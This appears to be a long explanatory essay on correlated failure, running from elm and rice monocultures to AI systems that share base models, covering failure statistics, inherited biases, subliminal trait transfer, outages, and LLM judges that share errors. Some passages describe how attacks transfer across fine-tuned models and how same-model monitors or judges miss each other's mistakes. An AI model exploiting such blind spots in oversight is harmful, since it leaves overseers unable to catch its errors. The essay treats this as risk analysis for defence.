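Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent relationship in natural populations, in contrast to the experiments. This may be because parasites can increase diversity as well as be hindered by it. A parasite that spreads best among close relatives kills more of the common types, so rarer types make up a larger share of the survivors. A heavily infected population can therefore be more diverse than a healthy one, even though diversity is protective. Experiments avoid this complication because the researchers set the level of diversity themselves. English elms resemble the experimental populations because a clone cannot become more diverse in response to a disease.

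Some natural populations did show the expected pattern. The correlation between diversity and parasitism was −0.54 among threatened species and −0.46 among island populations. Gibson and Nguyen added these two categories after registering their study plan, so the results are tentative.

### The rice trial in Yunnan

One of the largest crop trials took place in Yunnan, in south-west China, where blast, a fungal disease, was damaging the rice. Farmers planted mixtures of varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with single-variety plots as controls. Borromeo, Leung and Mew describe the layout as one row of glutinous (sticky) rice to every four or six rows of hybrid rice. The glutinous rice was highly susceptible to blast, while the hybrids were generally resistant.

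*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports that blast on the susceptible rice was 94% less severe in the mixed fields than in the control plots, and the yield was 89% higher. By the end of the trial, the farmers had stopped using fungicides.

The glutinous rice in the mixtures was no more resistant than the glutinous rice in the control plots, so the difference came from its neighbours. The researchers had interspersed the varieties to slow the spread of the fungus, according to Oregon State University's *Rice research* (2000). Losses to blast also fell in the other rice, by 25% in the first year and 55% in the second. This is about as good as evidence for premise 3 gets, because it comes from whole landscapes of working farms.

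The evidence also covers only mixtures in which at least four of every five rows were resistant. Two varieties susceptible to the same strains of blast would not have shielded each other. ECHOcommunity, an information service for agricultural development workers, points out that not every combination the researchers tried controlled the disease.

Some of the extra yield may also have come from better light, since the glutinous rice was taller than the hybrid. A later study, *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005), put the height difference at 35 to 40 centimetres. It again found over 90% less blast on the glutinous rice, and 30% to 40% less on the hybrid.

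### Host range

A mixture protects its members only if the pathogen has trouble infecting some of them. That depends partly on the pathogen's host range, the set of species or types it can infect. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, examined this using 211 effect sizes from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. Much of the data came from studies Gibson and Nguyen had used, so the results are not an independent check on theirs.

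Paplauskas measured "parasite success", which covers how well a parasite spreads, multiplies or kills. In diverse host populations, average success was 0.29 standard deviations lower, a fairly small difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.02 lower, so it only just excluded zero. Diversity had no clear effect on how much success varied between populations.

The benefit was clear only for parasites that infect a single host species. Diversity lowered the average success of these parasites by 0.54 standard deviations when they were genetically uniform and by 0.76 when they were varied. For parasites with several host species, the reductions were 0.42 and 0.23, and either could be due to chance. This suggests that diversity helps less against parasites with a broad host range, though it may still help.

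Paplauskas used the number of host species as a stand-in for how closely a parasite's genes have to match its host's, which is harder to measure. Paplauskas's earlier paper, *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* (2025), describes two extremes. At one extreme, each type of parasite can infect only the host type it matches. If a population contains ten equally common host types, a parasite leaving one host has a one in ten chance of matching the next host it meets. If the population is a single clone that the parasite matches, it can infect every host it meets. At the other extreme, one parasite can infect every host type, so replacing one type with ten makes no difference.

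Dutch elm disease seems closer to the second extreme. The fungus infects all of Britain's main native elms as well as the American elm. Martín and colleagues also think its aggressiveness depends on many genes whose effects largely add up, which is different from a match between one type of fungus and one type of elm. If so, variety among British elms was never likely to give the protection that the crop experiments might suggest.

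This inference has weaknesses because Paplauskas excluded plants and counted any parasite with more than one host species as having a broad host range. That definition groups an elm fungus with parasites that infect far more varied hosts.

Elms also differ in how much the fungus harms them, but most of the useful variety was in Asia, where several species, including the Siberian elm, resist it. In the experiment with artificial wounds, the fungus entered the wood of Siberian elms about as often as that of English elms, but the Siberian elms showed no outward symptoms.

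### Shared genes and shared susceptibility

Losses to a disease depend on whether the hosts are susceptible to it. Genetically identical hosts share any inherited susceptibility, but genetically different hosts can share it too, as the 21,000 American elm seedlings showed. The American Phytopathological Society, an association of plant disease scientists, accordingly describes the method as mixing cultivars that "vary in their susceptibility to specific pathogens". A grower who knows only that two cultivars differ genetically does not know whether mixing them will help.

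For AI systems, the equivalent question is how many of the base models in use have a particular fault. The number of different models is only an upper limit on the useful variety, which may be much smaller and may differ from one fault to the next.

Elm breeders had produced several cultivars, including the Commelin elm, that resisted the first fungus, and growers had planted resistant hybrids by the million. When the second fungus arrived, it ravaged some of them, according to *Different Responses in Vascular Traits between Dutch Elm Hybrids*, while hybrids with Asian parents coped better.

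The Wisconsin breeders tried to keep some diversity by releasing six different American elms together under one name, American Liberty. They had selected all six for tolerance to Dutch elm disease, but some later proved not very tolerant. Other American Liberty trees have reportedly died of elm yellows, a bacterial disease.

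## What correlated failure means in numbers

Premise 3 is that uniform components are more likely to fail together. The harm depends on how strongly their failures are correlated and on what links them.

This example uses 100 AI systems (N = 100), each with a 2% chance of failing on any given day (p = 0.02). A failure could be a wrong answer to a customer or a complete outage, since the calculation depends only on whether each system fails.

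The pairwise correlation, r, measures how strongly the failures of any two systems are linked. At r = 0 the two fail independently, and at r = 1 they always fail on the same days. If one system has failed, the chance that another has failed too is p + r(1 − p), where p is the usual chance of failure. When failures are rare, even a small correlation raises this chance sharply. With p = 2% and r = 0.1, it is 11.8%, almost six times the usual chance.

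### The same average, a wider spread

Correlation does not change the expected number of failures, Np, which is 2 a day in every case. Each system still fails on 2% of days, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the failures coincide. Correlation changes how far the daily count strays from 2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected number, is:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

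The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent systems. Each system contributes p(1 − p), or 0.0196, for a total of 1.96 across all 100. Correlation adds r times 0.0196 for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of systems. At r = 0.1, the pairs contribute almost ten times as much as the systems do on their own. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which applies the formula to AI models that vote on an answer, credits it to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

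The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1 (one shared fate) | 2 | 14 | 1 |

If the systems fail independently, four or fewer fail on about 95% of days. If they always fail together, none fail on 49 days out of 50, and all fail on the other. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

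The last column comes from the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)r). At r = 0.1, the share of systems that fail varies as much from day to day as it would with nine independent systems. Adding more systems barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with the same correlation, who are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that graded the same items and found them equivalent to about two independent ones.

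A shared model can also lower the failure rate p while raising the correlation r. Suppose all 100 systems switch to a better model that halves p to 1% but raises r to 0.3. The expected number of failures falls from 2 to 1, but the standard deviation rises from 4.6 to 5.5. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay, simulated a similar trade-off in a firm of 200 people who rely on AI. Average errors fell by 38% while worst-case quarterly losses rose by 56%, though these figures depend on assumptions about how readily employees defer to the AI.

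### The risk of losing everything

The effective number matches only the variance, so it can understate the chance that every system fails at once. If the 100 systems at r = 0.1 behaved like nine independent ones, the chance of all of them failing on the same day would be 0.02 to the ninth power, or about 5 in 10 million billion. The true chance could be 1 in 500, depending on where the correlation comes from.

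Suppose all 100 systems rely on one component that breaks on 1 day in 500 and takes every system down with it. On other days, each system fails independently with a probability of about 1.8%, which keeps its overall daily failure rate at 2%. The shared component produces a correlation of about 0.1 between any two systems' failures, and the chance that all 100 fail on a given day is at least 1 in 500.

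Suppose instead that each day has its own failure probability, which applies to all 100 systems, but that on any one day the systems fail independently of one another. The probability might be higher, for example, on days when customers ask unusually hard questions. If the daily probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the number of failures follows a beta-binomial distribution. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.1, the daily probability is below 1% on about seven days in ten and is occasionally very high. The chance that all 100 systems fail on a given day is about 10⁻¹⁴.

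| What links the systems | r | 10 or more fail | 50 or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 day in 29,000 | practically never | practically never |
| Varying conditions (beta-binomial) | 0.1 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 80 trillion |
| Shared shock | about 0.1 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| One shared fate | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same correlation because r depends only on how often pairs of systems fail together. A day with ten failures has 45 failing pairs, while a day on which all 100 systems fail has 4,950. One such day therefore adds as many failing pairs as 110 days with ten failures each.

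The risk of total failure differs between varying conditions and a shared component. Bad conditions can raise every system's chance of failing, but under those conditions each system still fails or survives independently of the others. Even on a day when each of the 100 systems has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 10^30. If a component that they all need breaks, all 100 fail together.

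A common risk measure ranks these two cases the wrong way round for anyone worried about total failure. Risk managers often use the number of failures to expect on a 1-in-100 bad day. That number is 23 under varying conditions but only 6 with the shared shock, because the shock is too rare to affect it.

Banks face the same difficulty with loans, since borrowers may default together. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every pattern of defaults consistent with a given p and r, treating all borrowers as alike. For 100 borrowers with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of one sixth, the number of defaults at the 1-in-100 level could be anything from 2 to 55. The beta-binomial figure was 29. Knowing r still narrowed the range, which ran from 1 to 100 without it. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) also treats p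 and r as the quantities that matter most, except at the extreme percentile.

People often worry about the extreme case for AI systems. Researchers also apply the beta-binomial model to AI. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how often a majority of an AI model's attempts at a problem will be right, which depends less on the extreme tail than an estimate of total failure would. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) warns that the beta-binomial model rests on critical assumptions that nobody can verify, including that the hidden probability follows a beta distribution.

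More data may not reveal the problem in time. In the shared-shock example, an operator who kept records for 500 days would have a 37% chance of seeing no shock. Without a shock, the recorded failures would be independent, so the measured correlation would be close to zero. The operator would learn more by listing the components that all 100 systems depend on.

### Common cause and contagion

Engineers call failures from a shared shock common-cause failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines these as failures of several components from shared root causes. Nothing has to pass between the components. In contagion, one component's failure causes the next. Both produce correlated failures, but they differ in how much warning they give and whether barriers help.

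Dutch elm disease was contagious and took years to do its damage, so deaths in one county were a warning to people in the next. Removing diseased trees promptly, as Brighton and Hove did, helped contain it.

A defect in a shared model can appear in every system built on it at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes, according to figures that Hatmi cites. Each machine received the update from CrowdStrike rather than from another machine, so isolating the machines from one another would not have helped.

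Common-cause failures sometimes give warning. A model may have a defect for months before an unusual input triggers it, and the systems that use the model may receive that input on different days. The first failure is then a warning about all the other systems, including those with no other connection to the one that failed. If a single event, such as an update or a particular date, triggers the defect in every system at once, there is no warning.

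In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analysed both mechanisms mathematically for a large fleet of AI agents built on one model. Contagion depends mainly on the branching ratio, roughly the number of other agents each compromised agent passes the problem to. If the ratio is below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a handful of agents, but above 1 it can spread through a large part of the fleet. If each agent is linked to ten others on average and has a 15% chance of passing the problem along each link, the ratio is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches 58% of the fleet.

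Barriers work well against an outbreak of this kind. If the operator splits the fleet into ten equal groups with no links between them, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most about 6% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee point out that barriers don't stop an attacker who can start outbreaks in all ten groups at once. Their model places the links at random, whereas real agents may have a few hubs that connect to almost everything.

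They proved that a larger fleet offers no protection against the common shock, because only independent faults average out as the fleet grows. In the shared-shock example above, an average of about 21% of the systems fail on the worst 1% of days, whether the fleet has 100 systems or a million. With independent faults alone, that figure would settle at 2% as the fleet grew. Only preventing the shock or exposing fewer systems to it lowers the 21%.

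The two mechanisms can also combine, as they did when the fungus spread among equally susceptible elms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes something similar in teams of AI agents, where one agent passes on a mistake and the next accepts it as valid. This is more likely when both run on the same model and so tend to miss the same mistakes.

Agents can fail together even when they don't share a model. Nagaraj and Lee considered agents with separate models that copy one another more when conditions are bad. If the agents ignore each other on calm days, but under stress each adds three quarters of the others' average harm to its own, the average harm across the fleet rises fourfold. Replacing a shared model with separate ones would not remove this risk, because it comes from how the agents interact.

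Insurers have reason to distinguish these cases, because one event could lead to thousands of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) classifies dependence on a few model providers as a single point of failure, and harm from interactions between different companies' agents as a separate, systemic risk.

### Why backups stop helping

Engineers often guard against failure by installing three copies of a component and taking the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, the chance of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. With p = 0.02 this comes to about 0.0012, so voting cuts the error rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 840. If all three share every error, the error rate stays at 1 in 50, the same as for a single component.

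Between those extremes, the source of the correlation matters again. At a correlation of about 0.1, the vote has about a 0.003 probability of being wrong under the shared shock and 0.006 under varying conditions. Varying conditions almost never make all 100 systems fail together, but they are worse for a three-way vote because it takes only two failures to make the vote wrong, and moderately bad days are enough to produce them.

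With a very large number of voters, the order reverses. *Odds Law* proves that the error rate of a majority vote then approaches the probability that circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. That probability is 0.002 for the shared shock and about 0.0001 for the varying conditions. If correlation never makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, the error rate still approaches zero, but more slowly.

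These calculations treat any two wrong answers as a lost vote, which is sometimes too pessimistic. If there are many ways to be wrong, the mistaken systems may give different answers. The correct answer can then win with fewer than half the votes, as long as it has more than any single wrong one. This advantage is also lost when the systems make the same mistake.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-out-of-three vote on a real task. Three AI models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard codes for nine substances, ten times each. On the seven substances with more than one code, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 attempts, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The vote masked all but one of these errors, but GPT-5-mini alone would have done at least as well. A vote can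 make far fewer errors than its average member and still be no more reliable than its best one. Nine substances were too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini alone would be more reliable in the long run.

It was also too small to show how strongly the models' errors were correlated. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore assumed that some fraction of the best model's failures had a cause that also made the other two models fail, and they varied that fraction from none to all. If all of the best model's failures are shared in this way, the vote cannot be more reliable than the best model alone.

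A vote also adds a shared component, the program that counts the answers. If that program fails once in every 1,000 uses, the error rate in the independent example nearly doubles, from 0.0012 to 0.0022. Steps before the vote can also cause shared errors. If an earlier step gives all three models the wrong page, they will agree on a wrong answer even if each reads the page correctly.

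## How a shared base model can make AI systems fail together

Premise 4 is that AI systems running on one base model are alike in the way that matters. Whether that is true depends on what goes wrong. An outage stops every product that calls the model, whatever each company has built around it, but a mistake in the model's answers may reach one product's customers and not another's.

### How many systems share a model

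Almost all the agents in the *AI Agent Index* rely on three families of models, which is the most direct sign of concentration. However, the index counts products, so an agent with millions of users counts the same as one with thousands.

The risk of systems failing together also depends on how evenly the families divide the market. The chance that two randomly chosen systems use the same family is the sum of the squares of the families' shares. If three families have a third of the systems each, the chance is 33%. If their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 46%.

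Many companies can also rely on the same supplier for finished tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used hiring algorithms from one supplier, HireVue. Those companies may not have shared a model, because a supplier can build a separate one for each customer.

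### Errors that systems inherit

If one bank's model wrongly turns down a good borrower, the borrower can try another bank, but that won't help if the second bank's model makes the same mistake. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components are more likely to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share they would expect if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, 1% of people would be failed by both. If 3% are failed by both, the ratio is 3.

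The researchers first varied the training data. They used German credit records and US census data to train simple models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. Some groups of models learned from identical records, and others from separate records from the same source. Models trained on identical records usually failed more of the same people, although overall error rates were almost the same in both kinds of group. Both kinds faced equally hard cases, so difficulty cannot explain the difference in shared failures. That difference disappeared as the training sets grew.

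The results for shared base models were mixed. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, into two models, one to judge whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings and the other whether they were wearing a necklace. They expected these two models to fail on more of the same people than two models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs, but they failed on fewer. The researchers suggested that the models trained from scratch had both learned quirks of that one collection, while CLIP had been trained on far more images.

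Failures also coincided more when the researchers trained only a final layer on top of CLIP than when they adjusted all its weights. They found the same with RoBERTa, a language model, although there they could compare only groups of people, not individuals. Adjusting less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights made failures no more alike than adjusting all of them, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how often systems will fail together. Neither experiment compared one shared base with several different ones, which is the choice companies usually face.

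In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging the tone of a text. On all 11 datasets, the three systems were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On recordings of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. Independent errors would have coincided on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three systems were wrong on 12.9%.

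Updates seldom helped people whom all three systems had failed. Cases that the other two systems had also got wrong made up 27% of a system's errors before it improved, but only 10% of the errors it corrected.

Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared components caused this pattern, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems. Some cases are harder than others, but for difficulty alone to explain the pattern, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Joint failure can also happen without a shared model. On photographs of skin lesions, the mistakes of two dermatologists coincided more than those of two AI models.

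In a 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues tracked job applicants across employers, using 4.2 million applications screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

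The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which others sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment coincided about as often as chance would predict. The jobs and employers were different, so this is an imperfect control, but it suggests that sharing a supplier adds to the risk.

Most of the pymetrics employers did not share a model, and only 42 models served more than one employer. But the employers did share a method, most of the games and the applicants' results, which pymetrics reused for up to 330 days. Someone who played the games badly once could have that result used in every application they made in that period, even if each employer used a separate model.

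Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs applies less here, because a screening program can recommend any number of people. They also acknowledge that a shared algorithm can still do harm when the number of jobs is fixed, because it may change who misses out. This would be especially troubling if it kept excluding people of one race or gender.

Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, come closest to testing premise 4 directly. They used hiring records from eight US companies, including records for 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of them. For each company, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA-2 on that company's own decisions. The eight models tended to wrongly reject the same applicants, whom the companies themselves had called back. Simpler statistical programs with no shared base were about as accurate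 but did not show this pattern. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers report a significant correlation without giving its size.

Fine-tuning can leave a base model's biases in place. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets, running each combination three times. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". In these biases, the finished models resembled others with the same base more than others with the same fine-tuning data.

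The resemblance was loose, however. Grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (they are completely separate). Two products on one base may therefore lean the same way on average but still disagree in many cases.

A base model can also affect systems that do not run on it. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from another model, called a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep biases from their base models. Two models trained with the same reward model could therefore pick up the same bias, even if their base models are unrelated.

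Security weaknesses can also persist through fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned descendants than attacks developed on unrelated models.

### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious route, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats anyway. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller Chinese model.

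They did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models. They explained this with a mathematical argument that, when the two models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that a pattern of numbers can pass on a preference only if both models have the same internal links between the two.

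Later work found that a shared base helps greatly but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the numbers experiment with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
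|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that experiment, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. The preference passed partly because the probabilities covered animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training signal, much less of the preference passed.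 Developers commonly distil models this way, so this result may matter more in practice than the experiments with numbers.

Abilities can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, and 32.5 points more accurate in a modified version of the experiment. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

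The effect is unreliable even within one family. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little of it in two Llama-3 models. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with tiny models and harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. Some of their strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

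None of these experiments involved a product in use, but they give companies a reason to check where their training data came from, because removing every explicit mention of a trait may not stop it from spreading. The nearest parallel among elms is infection through joined roots, which also passes mainly between close relatives.

### Losing the model altogether

An outage at the company that hosts a model is much like the shared shock in the example of 100 systems. Retiring a model has the same effect, but customers who get notice can test a replacement first. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids both problems, even if thousands of others use the same weights.

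Governments can also cut off access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the order to cybersecurity concerns. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

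There is little good evidence of how dependent customers coped. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so few products can have relied on them for long, and customers could switch to its other Claude models. Tech Times' *Claude Accuracy Degradation After Fable Ban Has a Name* (2026) reported that within two days some users were complaining that Claude had become less accurate. A return to weaker models could explain this, although Tech Times blamed a side effect of safety training.

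Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders worried a US decision could cut off their countries' projects.

A customer who used Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 as a backup would have lost both at once. Two models from one supplier can become unavailable together even if they give different answers. A backup from another American company would have worked in June, but an order covering several companies could have blocked access to that backup too.

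### Agents that check one another

Companies sometimes run several agents on one model and have them check one another's work. The Gradient Institute uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that a single unusual input will cause the same error in every agent. Whoever is supervising them would see only that they all agree.

Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the agents share errors. Suppose two agents answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 1.2% of the time. If the second agent repeats 60% of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on is wrong 6.5% of the time.

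Companies also use AI models to judge other models' answers. A judge built on the same base model as the one it evaluates may miss that model's errors and score answers higher when their reasoning resembles its own.

In its mid-2025 report, the institute regarded monoculture collapse as largely theoretical. It has since cited evidence that even different companies' models often share errors. Because that evidence comes from benchmark questions rather than from teams of agents at work, shared errors are better documented than the collapse they could cause.

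The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions. But good agents also agree on easy questions, so unanimity alone reveals little. To tell shared mistakes from correct agreement, an operator needs a different kind of check, such as a person or a fixed rule, on at least some of the answers.

Identical agents can also do badly without any of them making an error. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues analyse situations where each copy of a model does best by choosing differently from the others. They argue that learning keeps the copies identical, which often leaves them with a worse result than they could have had.

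For example, two delivery vehicles running on the same model may have to choose between two narrow roads. If they choose independently and with the same probabilities, they take different roads at most half the time. A dispatcher can easily fix this by assigning each vehicle a road, without changing the model.

### What differences between systems can stop

Premise 4 is nearly true for loss of supply. It is only partly true for inherited errors, because each system's own instructions, tools, data and safeguards can stop some of these errors.

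| Fault in the base model | Differences that can help | Differences that probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated fact | Search tools, the company's own documents | Telling the model to be accurate |
| Biased judgement | Instructions, fine-tuning data, fixed rules for some decisions | Better search tools |
| Tendency to obey malicious inputs | Limits on tools, separate filters, approval by a person | Fine-tuning for an unrelated task |
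| Model unavailable | A second supplier, downloaded weights, staff who can take over | New instructions, data or filters |

The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that it would reduce biased judgement only modestly, though Itzhak and colleagues thought that carefully worded instructions might steer a model towards more balanced answers.

Safeguards work best when they differ between systems. Suppose an input produces the same harmful answer in all 100 systems, and each system has its own check that independently catches 80% of such answers. About 20 systems then let the answer through. If all 100 systems instead share one check with the same success rate, there is a 20% chance that they all let the answer through. The average number of failures is 20 in both cases, but with separate checks the chance that all 100 systems fail together is practically zero.

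Many filters are themselves AI models. A filter built on the same base model as the system it protects may miss the bad answers it is meant to catch, and so add little protection. Limits on what a system can do are more dependable because they work even when nobody notices the error. For example, an agent without access to a company's bank account cannot make a wrong payment from it, whichever model the agent runs on.

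## Whether separately built models fail independently

A company that doesn't want to depend on one base model can buy from several suppliers. This helps if one supplier has an outage, but it helps against wrong answers only if the suppliers' models make mistakes on different inputs. Separate training doesn't guarantee this, because developers use overlapping data and similar methods.

### The same wrong answers

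*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of language models gave to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. It ignored correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

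| Measure | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement, same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement, same basic design | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra agreement, both models more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

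All the model pairs on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of those on HELM, agreed more often than if they had chosen at random. The last row compares two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average with two average ones. On HELM, this difference in accuracy matters far more than whether the models come from the same company. Kim and colleagues estimated the effects together, so the accuracy result is not explained just by a few companies making all the best models.

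In an especially odd case from the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Either the models share something undisclosed or the leaderboard's records contain a mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. On their similarity measure, 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

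All the models in both studies date from before mid-2025, and today's best models are much more accurate. If the trend has continued, they also have a larger share of their mistakes in common.

### Models that judge other models

Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because each judge accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. The judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have got wrong.

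Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

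Models used as judges also favoured similar models from other companies, so a company that avoids using a model to judge models from the same family removes only part of the bias.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then used the scores to simulate hiring. In the simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants in its own ranking. If the rankings were random and unrelated, the share of applicants whom all 20 firms reject would be 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3%.

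When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same 25% of applicants and left out the other 75%. Using different models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, but still left out far more applicants than independent rankings would have. When each firm used one company's latest model, exclusion was slightly higher than with random models.

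Independence is a strange ideal for hiring, though, because twenty perfect recruiters filling the same job would all choose the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Some of the CVs were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% mixes shared mistakes with justified agreement, and the simulation can't separate them.

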